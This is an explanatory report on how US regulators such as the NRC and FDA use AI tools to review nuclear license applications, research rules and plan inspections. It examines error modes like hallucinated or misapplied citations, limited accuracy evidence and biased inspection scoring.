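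The same companion helps decide how much review each section gets. One of Nakanishi's sample prompts has it sort every technical section of an application into three bins, using the NRC's guide to graded reviews, and name the criterion behind each choice. He describes the project manager's companion as useful for routine, administrative tasks, but this task can affect safety. A section in the wrong bin may get too light a review, and the stated reason will probably sound right because the model takes its wording from the guide. A specialist who chooses a bin before seeing the model's choice is much more likely to notice the mistake.

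### Summarizing the plant and the proposed changes

Another sample prompt is for a one-page summary in plain language. The companion uses the application and the plant's technical specifications to describe the type of plant, the changes the applicant wants, the reasons for the changes and how they would affect operation. Project managers can use the summary to prepare for the review team's first meeting.

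A company writes its application to win approval, and an AI summary can present the company's claims as facts. For example, an applicant may calculate that pressure in the containment building stays below the limit if both spray pumps start. The summary might say only that the pressure stays below the limit, leaving out the condition that the reviewer needs to check. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) cites research in which many widely used models overgeneralized the conclusions of scientific papers.

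The specialist who reads the containment chapter will notice a condition missing from the summary, but a manager who has only the summary may not. The prompt can require the model to attribute each claim to its source and cite the paragraph, so that the manager can check the few sentences that matter most.

A summary can also be accurate but based on the wrong document. If the collection contains last year's technical specifications, the summary may include a limit that the NRC has since changed. The manager can catch this by checking the amendment number against the current license. Nakanishi reports that AI performs best on curated input and promises that the NRC will not take shortcuts in preparing it.

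### Comparing values between chapters

To cross-check values, the tool takes every chapter and lists each parameter with its value, unit and page, marking any values that disagree. Suppose an uprate would raise a reactor's thermal power from 3,000 to 3,150 megawatts. The chapter on reactor cooling uses 3,150, but the one on the spent fuel pool still uses 3,000. The applicant may therefore have understated by nearly 5 percent the heat that the pool's cooling system must remove. The task suits software well because specialists who each read their own chapters could easily miss this discrepancy.

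Some differences are legitimate. For example, an accident analysis might use 3,213 megawatts, 102 percent of the new power, to allow for measurement error. A reviewer can resolve such a case in a few minutes by comparing the two pages.

Mismatches that the tool failed to mark are harder to notice. The tool may have skipped a value that appears only in a graph, or treated "rated thermal power" and "core power" as different quantities. The reviewer should therefore check the list for missing values. If the list has no power level from the spent fuel chapter, the tool probably didn't read that chapter properly. Comparing chapters also can't reveal a wrong value that the applicant repeated in every chapter.

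### Drafting questions for the applicant

The technical companion can check a new application against requests for additional information from earlier reviews. Given a section of the application and the earlier requests, it lists the questions that the section seems to leave unanswered. The reviewer can use this list to draft new requests.

Some of the draft questions will ask for information that the applicant has already supplied in another chapter. If the reviewer sends one without searching for the answer, both sides will lose time before the applicant points to the page. Other drafts will repeat questions that were never very useful. Nakanishi's team is asking which requests are still necessary, which is sensible because a tool that copies past practice will also copy its faults.

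A more serious problem is that the tool may miss a question no reviewer has asked before. If an uprate depends on a new type of fuel, for example, the most important question may not appear in any earlier review. Reviewers can guard against this by writing their own questions first, then checking the tool's list for anything they forgot. They should also be able to explain how the answer to each question could change their finding, whether they or the tool wrote it.

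### Drafting the safety evaluation

NRC reviewers write an early draft of the safety evaluation with gaps for unresolved points. Nakanishi calls it a safety evaluation "with holes". A language model can help by drafting text from a template, the application and earlier evaluations, and the NRC is working on templates for this purpose.

The danger is that a model drafting an evaluation may include a finding the staff have not made. Suppose the applicant has not yet answered a question about vibration in a pump. Pump sections in older evaluations usually end with the staff finding the analysis acceptable, so the model is likely to write the same ending here, where a blank would have reminded everyone that the question was still open. The model may also present the applicant's calculation as the staff's own.

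To catch these errors, the reviewer has to identify the staff work behind each sentence that states a finding, such as an independent calculation or audit notes. If there is none, the reviewer has to delete the sentence. This is easier if the template separates the description of the application from the staff's findings, and if only people write the findings.

### The FDA's Elsa

The FDA launched its AI tool, Elsa, across the whole agency on 2 June 2025, weeks ahead of schedule. According to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool*, the agency was already using it to review clinical protocols (the plans for drug and device trials) and speed up scientific evaluations. Elsa could also summarize adverse events and write code for databases, and would soon be able to help choose inspection targets. Some employees told the health news outlet Stat that they were worried, partly because the FDA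 had piloted the tool only for summarizing text.

Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025) reported remarks by Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, at an industry meeting. Walsh said about 6,000 employees a week were using Elsa by late June. He also said AI could potentially produce studies in real time from Sentinel, the agency's system for tracking the safety of products on the market. The agency's fastest Sentinel study had taken three to four weeks. Walsh did not describe a test of his prediction.

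Walsh also told the meeting that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because it has to give citations when staff work on documents. He later limited this claim to searches of document libraries in which Elsa is forced to give citations. Without a library, he said, Elsa could hallucinate like any other large language model.

Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that three FDA employees told CNN in July that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One said anything they didn't have time to double-check was unreliable. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, said he had not heard those specific concerns and that use of the tool was voluntary. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services said CNN had taken the agency's information out of context, and that its sources included disgruntled former employees and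 people who had never used the current version.

Walsh's narrower claim and the employees' reports can both be partly true. As Walsh acknowledged, a reviewer who used Elsa without a document library could have received an invented study. Forced citations can prevent this if the software takes each reference directly from the library, because the document must then exist. But the employees also complained about misrepresented research. Forced citations don't solve that problem, because a real document may not support the sentence that cites it. For example, Elsa might write that a drug caused no liver damage and cite a real trial that excluded patients with liver disease.

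The employees' anecdotes are good evidence that Elsa made serious errors, but they do not show how often, in which version, or whether the employees were using a document library. The official replies do not measure Elsa's errors either. Walsh's figure of 6,000 users measures adoption, and his confidence that FDA scientists would recognize a wrong answer is an assumption the agency could have tested.

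### Elsa 4.0 and the HALO data platform

On 6 May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the agency had by then replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The July 2025 complaints are therefore poor evidence of how often the current version makes mistakes.

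FDA staff previously had to collect documents and enter them into Elsa by hand. Now Elsa can search the agency's data itself. A reviewer assessing a new implant could use a single query to ask about earlier submissions, approvals of similar devices, clinical trials and reports of injuries. This should save time, but reviewers who no longer gather the files themselves may not know what an answer was based on. If the search misses a relevant source, the answer may still look complete.

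Athni warns that an error in such a search can spread to later steps of a review, and that correcting it could lengthen the review. He adds that the agency may not always have enough people to check the output, because the department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some of them. Reviewers who rely on Elsa for analysis may also gradually lose the skill to find its mistakes.

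The FDA's AI tool, Elsa 4.0, can draw charts, run custom agents and convert scanned pages into searchable text, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). The FDA states that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output, but the law firm considers it still unclear to what extent Elsa invents citations or misrepresents findings.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House committee in April 2026 that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. This figure again measures adoption. Tiffany Branch, an FDA office director, said that AI let the agency process freedom of information requests about 85 percent more efficiently. Processing these requests is not part of product review.

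The FDA does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for any version of Elsa. Staff could produce a useful one with fairly little work by checking 200 cited statements from real answers against their sources and counting how many are supported. To measure what Elsa leaves out, they would need a separate test using documents with deliberately planted defects.

### The Energy Department's Gordian test

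In a March 2026 test, Everstar's Gordian tool converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic high-temperature gas reactor into chapter 5 of an NRC license application. This is the applicant's work, although the test is sometimes presented as a faster way to regulate. The Department of Energy can authorize some demonstration reactors under its own rules, but a developer that later wants to operate the design commercially needs an NRC license, which requires much of the same information in a different form.

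FedScoop's report on the test lists the NRC as a collaborator. The Department of Energy (2026) names Microsoft, Everstar and two national laboratories, but not the NRC. Neither account describes NRC reviewers assessing the chapter.

In the test, the tool worked from three open-source safety analyses written by experts, along with NRC documents and federal regulations. Experts also wrote instructions for each stage, which required citations, specified what each section should contain and included checks on the output. A planned pilot with approved documents from willing participants would need a more secure computer system.

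An expert then checked the 208 pages for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar. The department praised the result's quality, rigor and depth in its announcement. Its spokesperson said more modestly in Nuclear News that the expert found it consistent with a "Revision 0" document, or first draft. The department was still developing a scoring system, so it published no accuracy rate.

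The published figure of one day covers only the time Gordian took to generate the text, not the expert's checking or any later corrections. The four to six weeks it is compared with is the department's estimate for a typical team. The department did not test this estimate by having a second team write the same chapter.

Gordian had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Suppose helium leaves a reactor at 700 to 750 °C in normal operation (the operating range), and the safety analysis shows that an important barrier against a radioactive release stays sound up to 850 °C (the safety limit). If an application gives 850 °C as the top of the operating range, the plant could run at 840 °C, where a disturbance that raised the temperature by 30 degrees would push it past the safety limit. At 750 °C, the same disturbance would leave a margin of 70 degrees.

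The opposite mistake also causes trouble. If the application gives 750 as the safety limit, a brief rise to 755 becomes a violation. Under US rules, a reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down and may not restart until the NRC allows it.

Both temperatures appear in the source documents, so a citation for either would lead to a real page that contains the number. A reviewer has to read the surrounding text to learn what the number means. When an application was drafted with AI, the regulator would benefit from listing every safety limit in it and tracing each to the analysis that established it.

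### The claim that AI cuts months from reviews

The NRC does not appear to have published any measurement supporting Sall's June 2026 claim, which Graham reported. The closest available evidence is the agency's record of planned and actual schedules, which lists six completed reviews.

| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Under the resource estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 construction permit | 21 | 18 | 6% |
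| Kairos Hermes 2 construction permit | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 13% |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 | 22 | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer construction permit | 27 | 18 | 11% |

The NRC finished all six reviews between one and nine months early. But it had completed the Hermes, Abilene Christian and NuScale reviews before it launched SimplifAI in August 2025. The Kemmerer review ended by mid-December 2025, so NRC staff could have used SimplifAI for at most the last five months of the 18-month review.

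The Kemmerer review took a third less time than planned but used only 11 percent fewer resources than estimated. If AI had done a large part of the work, the hours should have fallen more. More likely, the staff did much the same work but waited less or did more of it in parallel. The review also finished nine months ahead of the original 27-month estimate but only one month ahead of the later 19-month schedule.

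The NRC's other changes are substantial. For Hermes 2, it reused environmental information from its review of Hermes 1. It also adopted a model for license renewals that cuts the estimated hours for environmental reviews by about 30 percent. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) traces the agency's reforms to a 2024 law on faster licensing and a series of executive orders. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) already credited the NRC with reducing review times in October 2025, when SimplifAI was two months old. The NRC's *Efficiency in Action*, a March 2026 presentation, lists AI as one of seven efficiency strategies, alongside better scheduling and graded reviews.

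Sall may still be right that AI helps. A companion that drafts a plant summary could easily save a project manager a few hours, but saving hours does not always shorten a review. If staff save 100 hours and then wait eight weeks for the applicant to answer a question, the decision may come on the same day as before. The uprate applications the NRC expects would be a good place to measure the effect, if staff recorded working hours and waiting days separately.

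### Whether writing and questioning are part of safety work

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that licensing is meant to make the people responsible for a hazard understand and control it, so they object to treating licensing documents as an obstacle for AI to remove. UK rules explicitly require operators to demonstrate this understanding through a systematic safety assessment. Engineers identify what could go wrong, compare designs and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the documents record their reasoning. If a model writes the documents, a company could have a convincing safety argument that none of its engineers has worked through.

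Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that expert checking solves the problem, because subtle errors in fluent text are hard to find and people tend to trust a machine's output. They expect that careful checking could take longer than writing without AI. They cite a 2025 review by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments, and no studies of how automation affects the people supervising it. They also cite an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower.

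The programming result is weak evidence about licensing because it concerned a different kind of work and tools from early 2025. A test they cite, in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions, is also weak evidence because the questions came without source documents and both models are now old. The NASA finding is harder to dismiss because neither the NRC nor the Department of Energy has published the kind of measurement that Graydon and Lehman were looking for.

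Supporters of the tools reply that experts now spend too much time on work that needs little expertise. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said AI "can help our experts spend more of their time actually using" their expertise, FedScoop reported in September 2026. The Department of Energy wants AI to write first drafts so that specialists can focus on refining and reviewing them. Its spokesperson also said that Gordian finds missing or inconsistent information that might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. The example of the two power levels suggests this is plausible, but the department did not publish how many inconsistencies Gordian found or how many people had missed.

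Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the company Atomic Canyon want to automate parts of the review itself, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). Dave found no blocking issue in 95 percent of the exchanges between the NRC and advanced reactor applicants, and proposes that AI agents handle the routine ones. His figure supports the view that much of the correspondence is unproductive, but a reviewer often learns that an issue is harmless only by asking about it, and may understand the design better afterward.

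The strength of this objection depends on how much of the safety analysis engineers did before using the tool. It is weaker for Gordian, which began with analyses that experts had already written, so most of the safety reasoning existed. It applies fully if a developer asks a model to identify the hazards of a new design and then edits the answer. The finished documents might look similar, but a regulator can tell the difference by meeting the applicant's engineers and asking them to explain, without the document, why the limit is 850 °C and what would happen at 860 °C.

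## Researching laws, standards and past decisions

A reviewer who understands the engineering still has to find out what the law requires. If an applicant says its reactor can safely go eight hours without alternating current power, a condition known as station blackout, the reviewer needs to know whether eight hours is enough to meet the requirement. A text tool can answer in seconds and link to an official document, but the answer can be wrong even when the document is genuine.

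### What a reviewer has to establish

The reviewer needs the version of the rule that applies on the relevant date, which isn't always the newest. The NRC makes some engineering standards binding by naming a particular edition in a regulation. If the standards body then publishes a new edition, the old one remains the legal requirement until the NRC amends the regulation.

Every rule also has a scope. The NRC's station blackout rule, for example, has long covered only plants cooled by ordinary water, so it does not directly apply to a sodium-cooled reactor such as Kemmerer. A plant may also be exempt from part of a rule. The exemption is usually in the plant's own file, so someone who searches only the published regulations won't find it.

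Documents also differ in how binding they are. Statutes and regulations bind everyone within their scope. A regulatory guide usually describes one acceptable way to meet a regulation, and an applicant may propose another. The NRC examined more than 500 such guides in a 2024 assessment of its rules. A precedent, such as an earlier safety evaluation, shows what the staff accepted at one plant and why, but doesn't oblige them to accept the same thing elsewhere.

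Outdated versions are a particular problem now because the NRC is rewriting its rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that a rule effective on 8 January 2026 gave several regulations a conditional expiry date one year later. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, that rule mostly trims provisions that were little used or irrelevant, so outdated copies of them will probably mislead few reviewers. The wider overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight is more likely to leave a search index out of date.

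### Four ways to get the answer wrong

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) argues that a cited source must exist, support the statement, apply to the facts, be current on the relevant date and have the legal status that the answer gives it. In the paper's example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool could say yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

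The tool could make similar errors on the question about station blackout. It might invent a letter in which the NRC approved eight hours. This is the easiest of the errors to catch, because the reviewer will search for the letter and not find it.

The tool might instead cite a real guide that recommended eight hours, although the NRC has since replaced it with a revision that recommends sixteen at sites with frequent storms. The earlier version stays in the archive because it explains past decisions. If its wording is closer to the reviewer's question, the search may rank it above the current one.

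Even when it uses the current guide, the tool might write that the NRC "requires" eight hours when the guide only calls eight hours acceptable. A reviewer who believes this could reject a sound alternative, or approve the eight hours without checking whether the plant meets the regulation itself.

Finally, the tool might find that the staff accepted eight hours at an earlier plant. If they did so because that plant had a steam-driven pump that could cool the reactor core without electricity, the tool would be applying a precedent that does not fit the new design, which has no such pump. A short answer can easily include the eight hours and leave out the pump.

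### How often legal research tools make mistakes

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that search a legal text before answering, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four language models. The test used 317 expert-validated questions about the European Union's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counted as faulty if the evidence contradicted, or did not support, at least one statement in it. The table gives the percentage of faulty answers for three of the models.

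| Language model | Search method | Data protection | Civil code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Keywords | 20.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 | Meaning (vectors) | 36.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | Keywords | 30.9 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 | Meaning (vectors) | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Keywords | 29.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meaning (vectors) | 48.3 | 32.1 |

GPT-5 did better with keyword search and GPT-4 with search by meaning, so an agency has to test the combination it plans to use. Readers should treat the civil code figures with some caution, because the researchers also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted statements, and for half of the systems it is higher than the broader rate. That can't happen if both rates use the same judgments.

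A low error rate per statement can still produce many faulty answers. On the data protection questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 statements per answer, and 1.5 percent of its statements were faulty. If the errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁸ ≈ 24%

The measured share was 20 percent. Reviewers can therefore reduce the risk by asking narrow questions that need only a few statements in reply.

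GPT-5 has since had several successors, which may make fewer errors. The study also found that questions worded as a legal expert would ask them generally led to fewer errors than questions worded as a civil officer or citizen would. Most technical reviewers are engineers, so they may get worse answers than the agency's lawyers would.

Legal experts wrote a further set of 142 questions, and the systems also had high error rates on those with false premises. For example, if a reviewer asks which form a plant must file to use its automatic blackout exemption, the tool may name a form even though no such exemption exists. It is safer to ask first whether there is an exemption.

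Models may make more mistakes about past decisions than about rules. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent the models mentioned. The hallucination rate was 66.9 percent for precedents and 14.8 percent for laws. Giving the models the text of the laws lowered the overall rate for every model, which is a good reason to use retrieval. Some earlier rates were higher. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 test on federal court cases in which hallucination rates ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2.

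None of these tests used nuclear safety rules, so they can't predict the error rate of SimplifAI.

### Ontario Power Generation's retrieval system

*From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that Ontario Power Generation, which operates nuclear plants in Canada, built for a large regulatory archive. Canada's research council and its nuclear regulator supported the work with a grant. The archive contains filings to the Ontario Energy Board, which regulates the company's rates. It does not contain nuclear safety rules, but it is hard to search for similar reasons, including its thousands of pages, multiple versions and references between documents.

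The company's first system cut documents into passages of 500 to 800 tokens (words or word fragments) and combined two searches:

*S* = *α* · *S*(meaning) + (1 − *α*) · *S*(keywords)

Here *S* is a passage's score and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each search. The keyword search helps find exact section numbers. A second program reordered the results, and the model received 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of text. If that text didn't include the right passage, the model couldn't search again.

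In the next version, the model runs the searches itself. It typically retrieves five passages at a time, then rewords the question or limits the search to one year or exhibit. It can also have a second model read a whole document and return a summary. The latest version first divides the question into smaller ones and assigns some of them to other models. It opens a full document only if

Δ*U* > *λ*₁Δ*T* + *λ*₂Δ*C*

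where Δ*U* is the expected gain in evidence, Δ*T* the extra time, Δ*C* the extra cost, and the two *λ* values are weights that the designers choose.

A safety regulator could use similar filters to exclude precedents for other types of reactor and superseded rules. But the model infers the filters from the question, and a wrong filter would hide the right document. The rule for opening documents can also miss relevant text, because the model has to estimate what a document will add before reading it. It may stop at a passage that looks sufficient when the exception is three pages later.

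The researchers do not report accuracy scores, a test set with known answers or a count of remaining errors. They looked at 14 logged runs and call all six runs on energy board material "successful", but do not define the word. Even if it means "correct", the formula for clean test results gives an upper limit of 39 percent for the failure rate. The longest run took under four minutes, but the researchers say complex research typically takes 10 to 20 minutes, so the sample probably left out the hardest questions. They leave a controlled comparison of the three versions to future work.

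*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) gives some support to their advice to select passages carefully. It reports large gains from structured retrieval on a multiple-choice test about radio rules, but little benefit from inserting whole documents.

### Fabricated references in government documents

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Two local governments and two non-profit organizations sued. In a declaration for the plaintiffs, Kate Talmor reported that five of the seven articles cited in the notices could not be found as cited. Two of these seemed to be entirely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

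In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The ruling was preliminary, and he inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors. The notices also relied on a Supreme Court decision about schools without explaining why it applied to programs outside schools. He did not attribute this to AI, but it shows that a misapplied precedent can get into an official document even when the citation is genuine.

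South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because it contained fabricated references. News24 reported that several cited journals were fictitious, and the civil rights group Article One identified at least six invented sources among 67, according to *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the responsible minister admitted his department had not noticed the fabricated references before it released the draft for public comment.

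In both cases, people outside the department found the errors after publication. A safety evaluation for a minor change at one plant may never have readers as motivated to look up its references.

Writers may also have less reason to doubt an invented source, because it usually agrees with them. WHQR's *Assistant U.S. Attorney resigns after admitting to the use of AI* (2026) describes a federal prosecutor's brief that contained fake quotations. The judge observed that the fabricated parts seemed designed to support the government's case. This is to be expected from a model that picks likely words, because the source most likely to follow an argument is one that supports it.

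### Regulations drafted with AI

Language models may write parts of the rules that reviewers look up. ProPublica reported, from records and interviews with six employees, that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation safety. At a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. The department's general counsel later told colleagues, "We want good enough," according to notes of the meeting, and said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

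The evidence for the plan is strong because it includes the department's own records. Evidence that staff have already carried it out is weaker because it comes from a single employee, who told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. The department did not respond to a request for comment.

Other uses of AI in rulemaking are older and less controversial. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, said that agencies already use it to analyze the thousands of public comments that some proposals receive, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, writes that US agencies are also using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings, according to an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling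 on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't count the rules written with AI or compare their error rate with that of other rules.

### Checking a citation

A working hyperlink shows little more than that a document exists at that address. In the blackout example, links to the superseded guide, the guide that the tool wrongly treated as a requirement and the evaluation of the earlier plant would all work. A link also can't show whether the document supports the sentence that cites it, or whether the tool missed a later, contrary decision.

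Software can check automatically that cited documents exist, but the result depends on its database. As the full title of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) puts it, the coverage of the reference data "determines" the hallucination rate that a test reports. With an incomplete database, the software may report a genuine old letter as invented. A person therefore has to check any citation that matters, in five steps:

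1. Open the source. The reviewer looks up the document number in the official archive and checks that the title and date match. They then find the passage and decide whether it supports the statement. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board already requires its staff to do this.
2. Confirm the version. The regulator's current list shows whether a later revision exists. The plant's license, or the regulation that adopts a standard, may still refer to an older one.
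3. Read the surrounding clauses, including definitions, exceptions and any other sections they mention. *RIRAG* (2024) identifies references between documents as a particular difficulty for software that searches regulations. In the appeal example, the 60-day limit was in the next paragraph.
4. Confirm that the rule applies. The reviewer compares its scope with the plant, looks for exemptions and checks whether the document is binding. For a precedent, they list the facts that the earlier decision depended on, such as the steam-driven pump, and look for each one in the new design.
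5. Search separately for contrary authority. The reviewer uses an ordinary search, with words chosen to find the opposite answer, such as cases in which the staff rejected eight hours. Asking the same tool whether it is sure adds little, because it may search the same index and miss the same document.

If these steps take half an hour per statement, checking an answer with 18 statements would take nine hours. The reviewer can start with the statements that would change the decision if they were false. If there are three of those, checking them would take an hour and a half.

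## Planning inspections

A regulator that oversees 200 sites but has enough staff for only 60 inspections a year has to guess which sites have problems. Regulators have long based this guess on points systems and inspectors' experience. AI can help by calculating a risk score for each site or by reading the files and suggesting which ones to inspect.

### From past records to an inspection list

To build a risk score, analysts start with a table that has one row for each past inspection. The columns hold what the regulator knew about the site the day before the visit, such as earlier findings, event reports and overdue maintenance. The last column records whether the inspector found a violation. A program then looks for the weights that best predict the last column from the others. In a common method, logistic regression, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

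*z* = −3 + 0.4*F* + 0.3*E* + 0.02*M*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *F* is the number of findings in the past three years, *E* the number of events the site reported last year, *M* the number of overdue maintenance jobs and *p* the predicted chance of a violation. A site with three findings, two events and 20 overdue jobs has *z* = −0.8 and a predicted chance of 31 percent. A site with no findings, one event and ten overdue jobs has *z* = −2.5 and a chance of 8 percent.

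The analysts should fit the weights on older inspections and test them on newer ones, because a score can fit past data well and still predict badly. They also have to account for how much harm a violation could do. If a violation at the second site could harm ten times as many people, inspectors should visit that site first, even though a violation there is less likely.

The ranking determines only part of the inspection list. A planner first enters the visits the law requires and the follow-ups to earlier findings. The highest-scoring sites get most of the remaining places, and the planner may move a visit to combine it with another nearby.

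The FDA has ranked drug factories in roughly this way for years. Its 2018 manual *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* describes a score based on factors such as a factory's compliance history, its recalls, the inherent risk of its products and the time since its last inspection. The last factor raises the score of a factory that has gone a long time without an inspection, even if nobody has reported a problem there.

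### Asking a language model for targets

A language model can use information that a simple score leaves out. For example, if three event reports give different causes for the failure of the same pump, a simple count would record three events, but a model given all three reports might flag that the plant has never found the real cause.

An AI model that suggests which sites to inspect doesn't rank them by giving each factor a fixed weight, so nobody can calculate why one site ranks above another. The model may write a reason, but it may not be what determined the ranking. The ranking can change when someone rewords the question or puts the files in a different order. A site with long, detailed reports may also look worse than one that reports little.

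Testing is also harder. An analyst can test the model by giving it only the files that existed before a certain date and comparing its choices with what inspectors found later. As in an acceptance test, the answers must not be in the model's training data, so the inspections have to be more recent than that data.

A safer approach is for the language model to extract facts and a separate formula to calculate the score. For example, the model could mark every event report that describes a repeat failure and cite the sentence that shows it. Staff could check a sample of the marks, and the number of repeat failures would become one more column in the table.

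The FDA has said little about how Elsa fits into its planning. According to Axios, the agency did not specify what kind of inspections Elsa would help to target. In its announcement, the FDA listed choosing high-priority targets among staff's existing uses of Elsa, but did not explain what data Elsa used or whether its suggestions fed into the older site selection model. The agency does not appear to have published a comparison of violations found at sites Elsa suggested with those found at other sites, so there is no public evidence that Elsa improves targeting.

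### The NRC's research on inspection findings

In 2021 the NRC's research office proposed using commercial machine learning tools to decide which inspections to do first, and how often to inspect, in abnormal situations such as a pandemic. The plan borrowed from online shopping, treating licensees as "customers" and replacing customers' preferences with a "safety behavior" that software would learn from data (NRC, 2021).

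By the time work was under way, the aim had become to find "safety clusters", groups of incidents in which equipment failed in similar ways or for similar reasons. The data were inspection findings on reactor safety from 1998 to 2022. *Prioritizing Inspections using ML* (Mishkin, Vasquez and colleagues, 2023), a set of interim slides by the NRC's contractor, explains the method. Software turned the introductory text of each finding into a vector, compressed the vectors and looked for dense groups of at least 20. It then chose keywords to describe each group.

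One run sorted 14,937 documents into 63 topics. The largest topic shown on the slides was fire hazards, with 1,179 documents. One example described a plant that had stored more than 100 pounds of wood, and later three drums of lubricating oil, in an emergency switchgear room. A second run with different keyword settings produced 67 topics, including one on scaffolding too close to safety equipment.

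In the first run, the software left 5,325 documents, or 36 percent, outside any topic. Mishkin and colleagues note that it could assign each of these to its most probable topic, but doing so may put an unusual problem in a familiar group. Unusual problems may be more important to a safety regulator. These were early results, and the team had not yet started its trial runs.

An inspector preparing to check fire protection could use the clusters to read how similar lapses happened at other plants. But the clusters show only what kinds of problems inspectors have recorded, and planning also requires predicting which plant will have the next problem.

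The project's closing memo, *Machine Learning Future Focused Research (FFR) Project Closeout* (Valentin, 2024), reports that some algorithms summarized findings well enough to reduce the oversight staff's workload. It also reports that machine learning had "potential to identify safety clusters", but that the NRC needed more analysis to judge whether this was practical. The memo describes the project as a starting point for later research and does not measure whether it improved the targeting of inspections.

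There is no public sign that the NRC adopted the method. In November 2026 the NRC still listed inspection planning as an example of its research. The agency's AI inventory, which excludes research, has no entry for choosing inspection targets.

Any such model would be hard to train because serious findings are rare. According to the NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress, about 99 percent of inspection findings are of very low safety significance. If the same share applied to the 14,937 documents, only about 150, or two or three per topic, would describe anything more serious. A model could learn from the documents which problems are common, but it would have too few examples to learn much about which are dangerous.

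Future records may give models even less to learn from. The NRC is greatly reducing what inspectors must write about findings of very low significance. Its staff have also recommended sorting the underlying human and organizational causes into three categories instead of 23. Both changes save time, but a model trained on the older, fuller reports may work less well on the new ones. Homiack's *Advancing NRC Event Analysis* lists this problem, called data drift, among the issues to consider when using a classifier in regulatory decisions.

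The NRC has also tried simpler tools that find relevant documents for inspectors. *NRC Operating Experience Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (Carneal, Speer and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that sent event notifications to the right group of specialists with 60 to 90 percent accuracy, depending on the subject. Another tool matched the NRC's general letters to licensees with the relevant inspection procedures correctly 65 to 70 percent of the time. An inspector who relied on the second tool alone could easily have missed a relevant letter. Newer models may do better. The NRC is now working with its French and German counterparts on a method for using language software on event reports.

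### Inspectors find violations only where they look

Even a complete set of reports would omit violations that nobody found, so a site with no recorded violations may be safe or may have had few visits.

Imagine two groups of 100 sites, A and B, each with 10 percent of its sites in violation. Last year the regulator made 50 inspections in group A and 10 in group B, choosing sites at random within each group.

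| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 100 | 100 |
| Sites in violation | 10 | 10 |
| Inspections | 50 | 10 |
| Violations found | 5 | 1 |
| Violations found per site | 5% | 1% |
| Violations found per inspection | 10% | 10% |

A score based on recorded violations per site ranks group A as five times riskier. If the regulator divides next year's 60 inspections in proportion to the scores, it again sends 50 to group A and 10 to group B. Inspectors will probably find about five violations in group A and one in group B, which seems to confirm the score. The loop can even hide a higher violation rate in group B. If 20 percent of group B's sites were in violation, ten inspections would find about two, and group A would still look two and a half times riskier.

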